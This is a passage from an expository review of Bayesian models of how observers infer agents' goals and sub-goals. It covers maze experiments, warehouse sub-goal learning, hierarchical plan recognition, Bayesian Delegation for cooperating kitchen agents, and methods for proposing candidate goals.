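A small set of animations distinguished the models. In these, the alien went around the wall although the gap offered a shorter route to B. By the tenth step, its latest moves fit A and B equally well. People still rated A almost twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The motion-cue rule rated the two about equally likely. In some animations, the alien then stepped clearly towards B, and people immediately switched to favouring B. The single-goal model still rated A more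 likely, and the sub-goal model shifted only weakly towards B. The changing-goal model reproduced both judgements, with a β of 2 and a γ of 0.25. People therefore seem to remember the earlier path but let strong new evidence override it.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each path to its end, then rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point marked with a cross. Over 95 animations, these ratings correlated at 0.95 with the changing-goal model, 0.91 with the motion-cue rule, 0.58 with the sub-goal model and 0.57 with the single-goal model. In their 2007 analysis of the same kind of task, Baker and colleagues found a higher correlation for the sub-goal model, 0.78, but it was still well below the changing-goal model's 0.95. They also found that these retrospective ratings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings of people who had seen only the path so far, so knowing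 how the path ended did not lead people to conclude that the alien had been going there all along.

This result is weaker evidence against sub-goals than it looks. The sub-goal model's output was always the alien's final goal, so it was the same for every point on a path. A participant who thought that the alien had visited A on the way to B could reasonably answer "A" for an early point, and that answer would count against the sub-goal model. Baker and colleagues also suggest that participants assumed noisier behaviour because they had read in the instructions that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. They add that asking about past goals may have encouraged people to infer changes of goal. The best-fitting γ rose to 0.65.

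### When a detour suggests a sub-goal

The third experiment tested the difference between a sub-goal and a change of mind by asking people to predict the agent's next route. Twenty-three people, also from MIT, watched an alien travel to the same visible goal up to four times. After each trip, they saw two routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible sub-goal, and rated which the alien was more likely to take.

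People predicted the indirect route if the earlier paths had all bent at the same square when no obstacle required it. Their confidence rose with the number of such paths and the size of the detours. They predicted the direct route if a wall explained the bend, or if the earlier paths shared no intermediate point.

This time the sub-goal model did far better than the others:

| Model | Judging the goal during the action | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new path |
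|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Sub-goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion cue | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The single-goal model failed because it always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model and the motion-cue rule treated each bend as an arbitrary change of goal, so they predicted more such changes on the next trip instead of a return to the same square.

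An observer can explain any bend in a path by inventing a sub-goal, but the prior limits how readily it does so. Suppose the observer of the corridor thinks the cook is as likely as not to have a sub-goal, which could be at any of the nine squares. Any particular sub-goal then starts out nine times less probable than no sub-goal. If the cook takes one step right and then walks left to the tomato, a sub-goal at the turning point makes that step 13.5 times as likely as it would be without one, so the odds favor the sub-goal by only 1.5 to 1. If the cook turns after three steps, the odds are about 270 to 1.

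Repetition has a similar effect. Baker and colleagues give the example of a commuter who sometimes strays from the shortest route home from work. One deviation may be random, but a detour through the same place every day suggests an errand, such as buying groceries. The evidence is stronger if the commuter also passes through that place on the way home from a doctor's appointment.

Participants in the maze experiments seem to have used different priors in different tasks, and Baker and colleagues propose that they inferred from the paths which kind of explanation to use. To check this, the researchers calculated the probability of all the paths in each experiment under each model. The probability was highest under the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and under the sub-goal model in the third, and these were also the models that best predicted people's ratings. The match didn't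 extend to the runners-up. In the first experiment, the motion-cue rule was the second-best predictor of the ratings, but the paths were less probable under it than under any other model.

### Learning sub-goals from several paths

The maze model allowed at most one sub-goal, but many tasks have several, and there may be more than one way to do the same task. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) addresses both possibilities. The observer in its model watches several trips to one destination and infers how many sequences of sub-goals produced them and what each sequence contains.

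The likelihood of a path divides it wherever the agent reaches a sub-goal:

P(path | sequence) = product over all moves of P(move | position, current sub-goal)

The agent pursues the first sub-goal until it reaches it, then the second, and so on to the destination. Each move has its usual softmax probability given the current sub-goal. If the path misses a sub-goal or reaches the sub-goals in the wrong order, its likelihood is zero.

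This makes a detour very strong evidence. In the study's human experiment, each move had a penalty of 2 and β was 6. A step that adds two moves therefore lowers Q by 4, which makes it e^24, or about 26 billion, times less probable than an efficient step. If a sub-goal makes the detour the shortest available route, the same step is efficient, and hardly any prior against that sub-goal could outweigh the difference in probability.

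An efficient path is much weaker evidence of a sub-goal than a detour, because the agent could have passed through the place by chance, but repeated trips can eventually identify the sub-goal. Suppose a third of the shortest routes to a destination pass a certain shelf. A worker who has to visit the shelf always takes one of those routes, so each trip past it triples the odds that the worker has a sub-goal there rather than passing by coincidence. After eight such trips, the odds have grown by a factor of about 6,600.

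The observer also has to decide which paths share a sequence. Nakahashi and colleagues model this with a Dirichlet process, a prior for sorting observations into an unknown number of groups. A path joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of paths already in it, and starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant, α. With α at 0.015 and seven paths already sorted, the prior probability of a new group is about 1 in 470, so the observer adds another sequence only if the existing ones explain a path badly.

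There are too many possible groupings to check them all, so the program samples them by a method known as Gibbs sampling, which revises one part of the answer at a time:

1. Put every path in a group of its own and draw a sequence of sub-goals that could explain it.
2. Take one path out of its group. Score each existing group by its size and by how well its sequence explains the path. Score a new group by α and by how well all possible sequences explain the path on average.
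3. Choose a group at random in proportion to these scores. If it is a new one, draw a sequence for it.
4. Do the same for every other path.
5. Draw a new sequence for each group, based on all the paths now in it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times and count how often each sequence appears. The more often it appears, the more probable it is that the job includes it.

Nakahashi and colleagues tested the model in an imaginary warehouse with three destinations and nine items arranged in three rows. Each job had one or two lists of items that workers might have to deliver, with at most one item from each row. Workers could also pick up an extra item if it didn't lengthen their route, so a path through an item didn't prove it was on the list. The 29 participants, all adults in the United States, learned the rules by doing an example job. For each of 22 jobs, they then saw eight paths and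 inferred how many lists there were and what was on them.

The model correlated at 0.973 with the proportion of people who chose each list. An otherwise identical model that interpreted every path separately reached 0.644. A simpler rule that listed everything a worker passed reached 0.495, and one that counted the paths compatible with a list reached 0.267.

One job shows why the alternatives failed. Every path passed item 5 and at least one other item, so copying the paths never gave a list with item 5 alone. People and the full model both inferred that list because the workers went out of their way to reach item 5 and passed the other items by chance. In another job, every path was already an efficient route to the destination, and people and the model correctly inferred two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3.

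The correlation of 0.973 is high partly because most of the 63 possible lists for each job were easy to rule out. The alternatives had the same advantage, so the model's large lead over them is more informative than the correlation itself. Sharing evidence between paths made the biggest difference, since removing it lowered the correlation by more than 0.3. Nakahashi and colleagues also used the model in a simulated helper, which learned the sub-goals well from only a few paths.

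Their model does not favor efficient sequences, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If two lists would satisfy the same customer, a worker will usually choose the one that takes less walking, but the Dirichlet process weights each list only by how often it has come up.

### Where one sub-goal ends and the next begins

In the warehouse model, a sub-goal ends as soon as the agent reaches it. Similarly, each sub-goal in the grid kitchen has a completion condition, such as the presence of a chopped tomato. An observer who knows these conditions can often see directly when a sub-goal ends.

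Without them, the best clue is often a change in what the agent's movements are efficient for. The three steps right and the walk back to the tomato are inefficient as one journey to the tomato, but each part is efficient if the cook had something to do at the turning point. Until the cook turns, the observer sees only someone walking towards the lettuce, so a teammate who needs to know the sub-goal at that moment will probably guess wrong. If the stop lies on the direct route, there is no turn, and the observer needs several paths or a visible change at the stop.

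People can also divide behaviour into parts by noticing which movements tend to occur together. Nakahashi and colleagues cite evidence that adults and infants do this with unfamiliar sequences. They argue that this learning is less flexible because an observer who has only memorised sequences must learn new ones whenever the surroundings change. If someone moves the knife to the other side of the kitchen, the cook's steps will change, but an observer who knows the sub-goal is to chop the tomato can work out the new route.

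### Tasks within tasks

The warehouse has just two levels, destinations and items, whereas a three-course meal breaks down into dishes, then smaller tasks, then actions. Zhang and colleagues represent these levels explicitly in a hierarchical task network. For each compound task, the network lists the ways to break it into smaller tasks and any order those tasks must follow. As in the warehouse, the observer already knows the possible sub-goals, but has to work out which of these tasks the agent's actions belong to.

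A candidate task explains the observations if the agent could carry out a complete plan for it that contains the observed actions in order, possibly with other actions in between. If the observer sees a cook pick up an onion and later start cooking, "make soup" explains both actions because the cook could have chopped the onion unseen. To test a candidate, the program changes the planning problem so that every valid plan must include the observed actions, then gives it to an ordinary planner. The candidate passes if the planner finds a solution.

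Höller and colleagues developed this test in 2018 for a program that could only accept or reject a candidate. Zhang and colleagues add probabilities by modeling how the agent produces the observed actions. In their model, the agent first chooses a way to break down its task, usually one that takes less effort. It then chooses at random among the actions it could do next, and continues until every action is done. The observer sees some or all of the actions up to an unknown point. Calculating the exact likelihood would require summing over every possible plan, so the program estimates it from the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan overall.

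Comparing the shortest plan that fits the observed actions with the shortest plan for the same goal shows how far the agent has departed from what it would normally do. Suppose a cook could make soup in six actions, but the observed actions fit only an eight-action version. They also fit the only way to make stew, which takes ten actions. A program that looks for the shortest fitting plan would answer soup. But a cook who wanted soup would be taking two more actions than necessary, while one who wanted stew would be taking no extra actions. In a simplified version of the model that uses only this difference in length, stew is favored by e^2, or about 7.4 to 1.

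Zhang and colleagues tested the model on a kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals. When the observer could see every action so far, the first answer was correct in the following percentages of cases:

| Share of the plan completed | Zhang and colleagues' model | Earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 44.0 | 32.6 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 80.9 |
| 80% | 80.3 | 91.5 |

The full model was more accurate than the earlier program early on, when an observer most needs help, but less accurate later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later result to the test data, which came from planners that always minimised cost, whereas the full model allows for less efficient agents. The simplified version, which relies on cost, was almost exactly as accurate as the earlier program throughout. When the researchers removed a fifth of the actions at random, the full model lost most of its early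 advantage. It was correct in 4.9 per cent of cases at the first stage, against 4.0 for the earlier program, and in 21.8 per cent at the second, against 22.0.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the correct meal was often among the model's top three answers, as in 97.4 per cent of cases at the 60 per cent stage. This could help an assistant that can prepare for several possibilities, but the figure can't be fairly compared with the accuracy of a program that gives only one answer. All these figures also concern the whole meal. The plan that explains the observations assigns each action to a smaller task, but the researchers didn't measure how often it identified the task in progress. They also didn't compare the model with people.

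They also examined how a single unrelated action affects the earlier program. It correctly recognised a cook making spaghetti carbonara, but when the researchers inserted the action "add milk to a second pan", it inferred that the cook was making vanilla pudding as well. When they instead inserted "add spaghetti to a third pan", no plan fitted and the program gave no answer. In theory, the new model can treat such an action as irrelevant and keep carbonara as a possibility. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this fully because they had no planner that allowed for unrelated actions.

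### Movement for its own sake

Sometimes no further goal, such as running an errand or cooking a dish, explains an agent's actions. For example, a dancer who slides left, slides right and jumps isn't moving efficiently towards any location. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, propose that observers then infer that the movements themselves are the goal.

In their first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim appeared to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said this was his intention. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said he intended the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide", and 33 suggested an outside goal, such as reaching for something.

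These answers affected what people expected next. Among those who thought the movements were the goal, 84 per cent expected the pattern to continue. Among those who saw the same empty scene but inferred an outside goal, only 58 per cent did, which is no better than chance. The participants therefore seem to have inferred Tim's goal and not merely described what they saw. A second experiment supports this. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 people said that he intended the movements, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself.

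Schachner and Carey explain why this is a last resort with the same reasoning that supports the prior against sub-goals. Any sequence of movements could be a goal in its own right, so the prior probability of such goals is spread over a vast number of candidates, each far less probable than an ordinary goal such as reaching a box. A movement goal becomes the best explanation only if the movements are clearly intentional and no ordinary goal makes them efficient. They also expect that people who see someone open a box in an unnecessarily elaborate way will infer two sub-goals, performing the movements and opening the box. This extends the idea of a sub-goal beyond a state to bring about, because the agent also cares about how it moves.

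Their third experiment, with 154 adults, included a reversal much like the woman's in the street. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he only moved towards the box, nobody thought the jumping was his goal. When he went back and forth, 33 to 43 per cent did, but 40 to 53 per cent still inferred an outside goal. The number of repetitions made no significant difference to how many people thought jumping was the goal. Some said Tim was hesitating over whether to put the star in the box, and one suggested he had become scared and backed away.

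## Working out who is doing which sub-task in a team

An observer may need to infer team members' sub-goals together, because one member's actions can make sense only in light of what another is doing. Suppose a counter divides a kitchen, with the tomatoes on one side and the knife on the other. The cook on the tomato side picks up a tomato and puts it on the counter. This would be pointless for a cook working alone, who couldn't reach the knife, but it makes sense if a partner on the other side is going to chop the tomato.

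Teammates may also divide the work, and then what one cook is doing affects what the other is likely to do. If cook 1 is chopping the tomato, cook 2 is probably more useful working on the lettuce. The cooks can also get in each other's way, so some moves serve no sub-goal directly. Wang and colleagues describe a cook in an open kitchen who moves down one square. The cook may be fetching a plate, walking around the other cook to reach the food, or making room for the other cook to pass.

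### Bayesian Delegation step by step

Bayesian Delegation handles these cases by inferring a task allocation, which assigns every cook to a sub-goal. Two cooks and two sub-goals give four allocations: two in which the cooks split the work and two in which they share a sub-goal. Each cook runs the following procedure independently, without communicating:

1. List every allocation in which the starting conditions of all the assigned sub-goals hold.
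2. Give each allocation a prior. For each sub-goal in it, estimate V, the cost of finishing from the present state, then add up the values of 1/V.
3. Choose the most probable allocation and take the best action for one's own part in it.
4. Once everyone has moved, multiply the probability of each allocation by the likelihood of all the cooks' actions under it.
5. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
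6. If the set of available sub-goals has changed, return to step 1 and start again with a new prior. Otherwise, return to step 3.

In symbols, the prior and the update are

P(allocation) ∝ sum over its sub-goals of 1/V

P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × product over time steps and cooks of P(cook's action | state, cook's sub-goal)

The last term is the softmax likelihood from the corridor example, with one factor for each cook.

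The prior adds one term for each separate sub-goal, and each term is larger when the sub-goal takes fewer steps, so it favours dividing the work as well as finishing quickly. If each cook would need 10 steps to finish a separate sub-goal, the split gets a weight of 1/10 + 1/10. A shared plan for one of those sub-goals has only one term, so it gets a higher weight only if it takes fewer than five steps. Wang and colleagues' first version of the model used the inverse of the distance between the two objects the cooks had to bring together. That prior didn't depend on where the cooks were standing, so it couldn't favour plans in which the nearer cook did the job.

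The model discards earlier evidence when it restarts from a new prior, which happens when a sub-goal is completed or a new one becomes available. Until then, the evidence keeps its full weight, whereas in the changing-goal model of the maze experiments it lost a little weight at every step. Restarting at these points suits a kitchen, where cooks often change jobs when something is finished. But a cook who gives up on the lettuce halfway does not trigger a restart, so the earlier steps continue to count as evidence for the lettuce.

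A restart can also discard useful evidence. If cook 1 finishes chopping the tomato while cook 2 is carrying the lettuce to the knife, the restart discards the evidence from cook 2's walk. The new prior makes up for some of this loss, because cook 2 is now close to finishing, which makes 1/V for the lettuce large.

Each cook infers its own sub-goal along with its partner's. It ignores its private knowledge of what it was trying to do and uses only the history that any onlooker could have seen. This helps the cooks converge on the same allocation of sub-tasks, since they all reason from the same evidence. They may still disagree, because each cook's planner estimates the values of actions with some randomness.

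It also allows a cook to give up its own sub-goal when the team's actions favour another allocation. Wang and colleagues found that simpler agents often got stuck when two of them held objects that they needed to combine, such as a plate and some lettuce. One had to put its object down for the other to collect, which an agent that considers only its own intentions is unlikely to do.

### Two cooks and four allocations

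Suppose cook 1 is four steps from finishing the tomato and eight from finishing the lettuce, and the distances are reversed for cook 2. Working together on either job would take them four steps. Each cook then takes one step towards the nearer job. As in the corridor, this step has a likelihood of about 0.74 if the cook is doing that job and 0.06 if the cook is doing the other.

| Allocation | Sum of 1/V | Prior | Likelihood of both steps | Posterior |
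|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 tomato, cook 2 lettuce | 1/4 + 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.74 × 0.74 | 0.922 |
| Cook 1 lettuce, cook 2 tomato | 1/8 + 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.06 × 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Both tomato | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.74 × 0.06 | 0.037 |
| Both lettuce | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.06 × 0.74 | 0.037 |

The probability of the efficient split rises from 0.4 to about 0.92 after each cook takes a single step. With equal priors it would have reached 0.86, the same as if the observer had considered the cooks separately. Each cook would then be doing the nearer job with probability 0.74 / 0.80, or 0.925, and 0.925 squared is 0.86. So in this example, only the prior connects the observer's inferences about the two cooks.

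That connection is more useful when one cook's action is uninformative. Suppose cook 1 steps towards the tomato and cook 2 stays still, which cook 2 is equally likely to do whichever job it has. The probability that cook 2 is assigned to the lettuce, alone or with cook 1, rises from 0.60 to 0.66, although cook 2 hasn't moved. The observer is still unsure whether cook 2 will help with the tomato, because the efficient split now has a probability of 0.63 and the shared tomato plan 0.32. Bayesian Delegation acts on the most probable allocation regardless of how probable it is, so it would treat this 0.63 just like the 0.92.

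The example treats the cooks' actions as independent even when they share a sub-goal. It assigns cook 2's step towards the lettuce a likelihood of 0.06 under the shared tomato plan, as if cook 2 had to finish the tomato alone. But cook 1 can finish it alone in four steps, and the shared plan also takes four, so cook 2's help saves no time. If the observer evaluated the two cooks' moves together, cook 2's three actions would be about equally good, each with a likelihood of about a third. With the same correction to the shared lettuce plan, the probability of the efficient split reaches only 0.69.

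Wang and colleagues' main formula also has a separate factor for each cook, but their pseudocode evaluates the cooks' combined action for each sub-goal. The difference matters most when one partner has little to contribute, because almost anything that partner does is then compatible with a shared plan.

### Planning around a partner and planning with one

Once a cook has chosen an allocation, it must decide where to move. If its partner has a different sub-goal, the cook first predicts what the partner would do if everyone else stood still. It then adds those predicted moves to its model of how the kitchen changes and plans its own best route. For example, if a narrow gap connects the two halves of the kitchen, a cook that expects its partner to come through the gap can wait or leave its food on the counter for the partner to collect.

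In its prediction, the cook allows for its partner's movements but assumes that the partner isn't allowing for the cook's. This deliberate simplification avoids an endless regress in which each predicts what the other predicts, but two cooks who both plan this way can make the same adjustment. Wang and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with two agents who repeatedly step left and right together and never get past each other. They call an action that undoes the previous one a "shuffle" and count shuffles to measure poor coordination.

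If the cooks share a sub-goal, each one plans as if a single controller were moving them both. Each cook has five possible actions, so the controller chooses among 25 pairs. The cook works out the best sequence of pairs, then carries out its own half. This planning leads the cooks to pass food across the counter, though Wang and colleagues didn't program them to do so. The quickest way to get a tomato to a knife on the other side is for one cook to put it down and the other to pick it up.

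No such controller exists, and each cook imagines its own. If two plans are equally good, the cooks may choose different ones, and each then waits for the other to bring the plate. The next round of inference may resolve this, since each cook can see that its partner hasn't moved.

A correct inference is also of little use to an agent that doesn't act on it. Bayesian Delegation reconsiders the allocation at every time step, but many newer agents use a large language model to choose a skill that lasts for many steps, such as fetching and chopping an onion. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that correctly infer that a partner has switched jobs but continue with a plan that is no longer useful. The paper's program infers the partner's current skill by inverse planning. If the partner does something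 very unlikely under the program's latest confident estimate, the program interrupts its current skill and plans again. It checks for this before updating the estimate, because the updated estimate may already explain the surprising action.

### Finished parts and larger teams

Bayesian Delegation treats a shared sub-goal as active until its completion condition holds, so an agent can't tell when its own part is done. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a cook passes a tomato across the counter for a partner to chop. The first cook has nothing more to do for that sub-goal and could fetch a plate while the partner chops. But because the tomato is still unchopped, the model keeps the first cook assigned to chopping it or to another sub-goal that can start now.

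This also limits how well the model can infer people's sub-goals. A person who had passed the tomato across might well go for the plate at once. The model gives plating a probability of zero until some food has been chopped, so it would have to assign the walk to the plates to one of the sub-goals already available. It would probably treat the walk as noise or as a sign that the person had gone to chop something else. A softmax likelihood can't correct this mistake, because a prior of zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

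Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method scales poorly with the number of agents, because each one has to compute plans for all the others as well as for itself. With four available sub-goals, the number of allocations also grows quickly, from 16 for two cooks to 64 for three and 4,096 for six. If all the cooks share a sub-goal, the imaginary controller has to consider 25 combinations of actions for two cooks and 15,625 for six. The simulations used teams of two and three.

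They suggest that larger groups rely more on norms and roles. For example, one cook could always give way to the other in the kitchen with the narrow gap, or both could always move clockwise in the open kitchen. Such rules are less flexible than inference, but a cook who knows them can predict a partner's next move without working out the partner's sub-goal.

### When the actions aren't enough

Even in a small team, it can be hard to tell who is doing what if different goals begin with the same actions. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian Delegation as a baseline in a cooking task where a robot has to infer which of up to 30 meals a person is making. They report that the baseline gives too much weight to steps that several recipes share, which leaves its belief spread over too many meals.

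Their robot tries to create situations where the person's next action will be more revealing. For each state, it compares the likely actions of people with different goals and adds up the differences between every pair of goals. In the corridor, the total is large when the tomato and the lettuce are on opposite sides and zero when both are to the left. The robot looks several moves ahead and balances the information it would gain against progress on the meal. Ghose and colleagues found that it inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the baselines. Their method assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout, so it doesn't cover someone who moves from one sub-goal to another.

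Teammates who can talk can simply tell each other what to do. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied how an observer combines a team's actions with one member's instructions to another. They used a two-player version of the *Doors, Keys & Gems* maze, in which a human character and a robot work together so that the human can pick up one of four gems. The robot can collect keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems.

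In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door, with the red gem nearer the red door and the yellow and blue gems nearer the blue one. The human asks the robot, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Before the robot moves, an onlooker can infer that the human probably wants the yellow or blue gem, because the human wouldn't need help to get the green gem and would have asked for the other door to get the red one.

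The model that Ying and colleagues developed makes this inference by adding one factor to inverse planning:

P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan for goal) × P(actions | plan for goal)

To calculate the new factor, the model finds the team's best plan for each gem and keeps only the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door. If there are any, the model assigns a 95 per cent probability to the human giving an instruction, so any instruction is evidence that the human needs help. A version of GPT-3 then estimates how probable the exact words are as a request for those actions.

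The model treats the team as a single agent with one goal and one plan, so the observer doesn't have to work out what each member believes about the other. The imaginary controller serves the same purpose for cooks who share a sub-goal. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is peculiar, since members who already shared a plan would have no reason to describe it to each other.

To measure what the instruction adds, they showed animations of the team to 120 people in the United States. Half of them saw the instruction at the start and half didn't. At four or five points in each animation, participants selected all the gems that they thought were likely to be the goal. The average probability that they gave to the true goal was:

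| Point in the animation | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start, before any action | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Middle judgement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Last judgement | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Without an instruction, people began close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. With one, they began at about 0.5, as they would if a typical instruction narrowed the choice to two. The advantage then shrank from 28 percentage points to 12 and then to 2. People who had read the instruction learned little from the first half of the actions, presumably because the robot spent much of it following the instruction. They still learned from the later actions, since a human who asks the robot to unlock the blue door could want either of the two gems behind it.

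The instruction also made people agree more. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.150 with it and 0.188 without it. In the maze with the blue door, people who saw only the actions still considered the green gem possible after the robot had picked up the blue key. Their judgements didn't match those of people given the instruction until the robot unlocked the door.

These figures may overstate how much instructions help in ordinary teamwork. The researchers wrote all 20 instructions, placed each one at the start, and made every one fit what the team went on to do. Real speakers may leave out a step or ask for something that isn't part of the best plan, which the model doesn't allow for. The study also asked participants about the final goal, not the current sub-goal. "Unlock the blue door" more or less states the robot's next sub-goal, so the instruction would probably have helped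 participants even more at the start if they had been asked about that.

*Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) applies the same idea to sub-goals by adding messages to Bayesian Delegation. Its agents multiply the probability of each allocation by the likelihood of the actions, as before, and by the likelihood of anything a partner says. Suppose cook 1 has stepped towards the tomato and cook 2 has stayed still, so the efficient split has a probability of 0.63. Cook 2 then says, "I'll get the lettuce." If cook 2 is nine times as likely to say this when assigned to the lettuce as when assigned to the tomato, the probability of the efficient split rises to 0.91 before cook 2 takes a step.

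An agent in this system speaks when its uncertainty about the allocation, measured by Shannon entropy, is at least 70 per cent of the maximum. In the two-cook example, uncertainty starts at 96 per cent of the maximum, so both agents would speak. If neither spoke and only cook 1 moved, it would fall to 61 per cent, and both would then stay silent even though they couldn't be sure whether cook 2 would help with the tomato. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over allocations, which isn't the same as how much a message would help. Groholski and colleagues note a related weakness, that the rule may not reflect what a partner already knows.

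The agents worked in simulated kitchens where new orders arrived as they worked. When they could see the whole kitchen, agents that talked did about as well as those that didn't, because they could already infer each other's sub-goals from their actions. When each agent could see only its own side and a shared counter, talking saved an average of 18 time steps. Agents could also use messages to infer things they couldn't see, since a partner who announces that it will make a dish alone must have the ingredients within reach. Sending messages carried no penalty in the simulation, the messages always arrived, and each kitchen was tested only six times with each number of orders, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

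## Where the list of candidate sub-goals comes from

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the sub-goals on the observer's list. If the agent's actual sub-goal is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the observer can become confident in the wrong sub-goal.

Suppose the observer in the corridor considers only two sub-goals, fetching the tomato on the left and fetching the lettuce on the right. The cook actually wants a plate for a cheese sandwich, which isn't in the recipe. The plates are at the end of a side passage that leaves the corridor three steps to the right, just before the lettuce. With β = 1.3, the cook's three steps to the right make the odds about 2,400 to 1 in favour of the lettuce. Every step the cook then takes down the side passage leads away from both ingredients, so it is equally improbable under either sub-goal and the odds don't change. The observer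 remains more than 99.9 per cent sure that the cook wants the lettuce, however far the cook walks towards the plates.

The only sign that the list is missing a sub-goal is a low value for the total probability that the observer divides by. The first three steps along the passage have a combined probability of about 0.00016 under either listed sub-goal, but about 0.39 if the cook wants a plate. An observer who tracked this total could tell that both listed sub-goals explained the steps poorly, but would still have to think of getting a plate as a possible sub-goal.

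If the right sub-goal is on the list, a few actions can make it the most probable candidate even when its prior is small. For example, if fetching a plate has a prior of 0.01 and the two ingredients share the rest equally, the plate is about 3.7 times as probable as the lettuce after the cook takes two steps into the passage. A general "something else" candidate, which makes every action equally probable, gains probability more slowly. With a prior of 0.1, it overtakes the lettuce only on the third step, and a teammate can't learn from it what the cook is doing. Listing every conceivable sub-goal is impractical because the observer has to plan for each one.

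### Lists from a task description

Bayesian Delegation takes its list from the recipe. Wang and colleagues search outwards from the raw ingredients, one step at a time, and keep every step that lies on a shortest route to the finished dish. For *Salad*, the three possible orders of steps together give nine sub-tasks: two for chopping, six for combining and plating, and one for delivery.

All nine sub-tasks the search produces bring two things together, so the list omits other things a cook might do, such as moving a tomato out of the way or making room for a partner. These omissions matter less in a study where both cooks are working on the recipe and the people rating them choose from the same available tasks. Hierarchical goal recognition has the same limitation because someone has to write down the task network.

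Recent experiments often give participants the list too. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, the model's inferences about goals and actions correlated with people's at 0.88. But participants had only two possible goals to choose between, so they didn't have to come up with the agent's goal themselves.

### Proposals prompted by what the agent does

In everyday life, observers aren't given a list of possible sub-goals, and a complete one could be enormous. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They used *Block Words*, the game of spelling with lettered blocks, but didn't give people a fixed list of words. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

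The researchers suggest that people use the sub-goals an agent has already achieved to think of its larger goal. A boiled kettle brings tea to mind, and part of a word suggests ways to complete it. But these suggestions need checking. Suppose the agent puts an "i" on top of "nk", which suggests "pink", and then puts a "t" on top of the separate "p". The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but an agent who wanted that word would be unlikely to cover the "p".

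Their algorithm therefore combines proposals with inverse planning. It extends SIPS, the method from 2020 that simulates agents with limited planning, and repeats these steps after every action:

1. Propose N new words, using a model of which letters tend to follow which. Usually, complete the tower that the agent has just added to.
2. For each new word, simulate how an agent who wanted it would have planned from the beginning.
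3. Give the word a weight equal to its prior times the likelihood of all the actions so far, divided by the probability of proposing it.
4. Multiply the weight of each word kept from earlier by the likelihood of the latest action.
5. Draw N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merge any duplicates.

The division in step 3 prevents a word from gaining weight merely because the program proposes it often. If the program is five times as likely to propose "pink" as "sink", but both words have the same prior and explain the actions equally well, each proposal of "pink" receives a fifth of the weight of each proposal of "sink". This correction works only on average, and a word that the program never proposes gets no weight.

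To test the algorithm, the researchers asked 100 people in the United States to guess words as they watched the agent. Each person saw eight of 16 scenarios and could type any words of three to eight letters, then add or remove guesses as the agent continued. The bonus for including the right word was larger if the list was short. In some scenarios, completing the visible letters was enough to find the word. In others, the agent's moves ruled out an obvious completion, the first few moves were misleading, or the word was uncommon.

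The researchers compared the algorithm with one that made proposals without checking them, and with exact inference over every valid word. They measured similarity to people's guesses by intersection over union, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. They avoided correlation here because it can be high just because both distributions contain many zeros.

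| Method | Similarity to people | Probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and planning, two words kept | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| Proposals only, two words kept | 0.303 | 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.31 |

The combined method was the most similar to people, although the two halves of the participants were more similar to each other, at 0.44. Its clearest practical advantage is that it was about 90 times as fast as exact inference. Its small lead in accuracy is less convincing, because the results varied widely between runs when it kept only two words. The best evidence that people check their guesses is that both they and the combined method were considerably more accurate than unchecked proposals in scenarios where a move ruled out an obvious word.

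People also failed to think of some words. In one scenario, the word was "chump", but the agent's moves made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most people didn't guess "chump" until the last step, and neither sampling method did much better with two words. Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior. A program that imitates people closely may therefore overlook the same possibilities they do.

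The checking stage can't fully make up for poor proposals, because planning can eliminate bad words but not add good ones. When the program completed a randomly chosen tower instead of prioritizing the latest one, its similarity to people fell from 0.354 to 0.294.

A model of letter sequences also doesn't apply to kitchen tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed drawing on large language models for knowledge of which sub-goals go together. Much of the later work instead uses a language model to generate the candidate sub-goals directly.

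### Language models that write the hypotheses or the model

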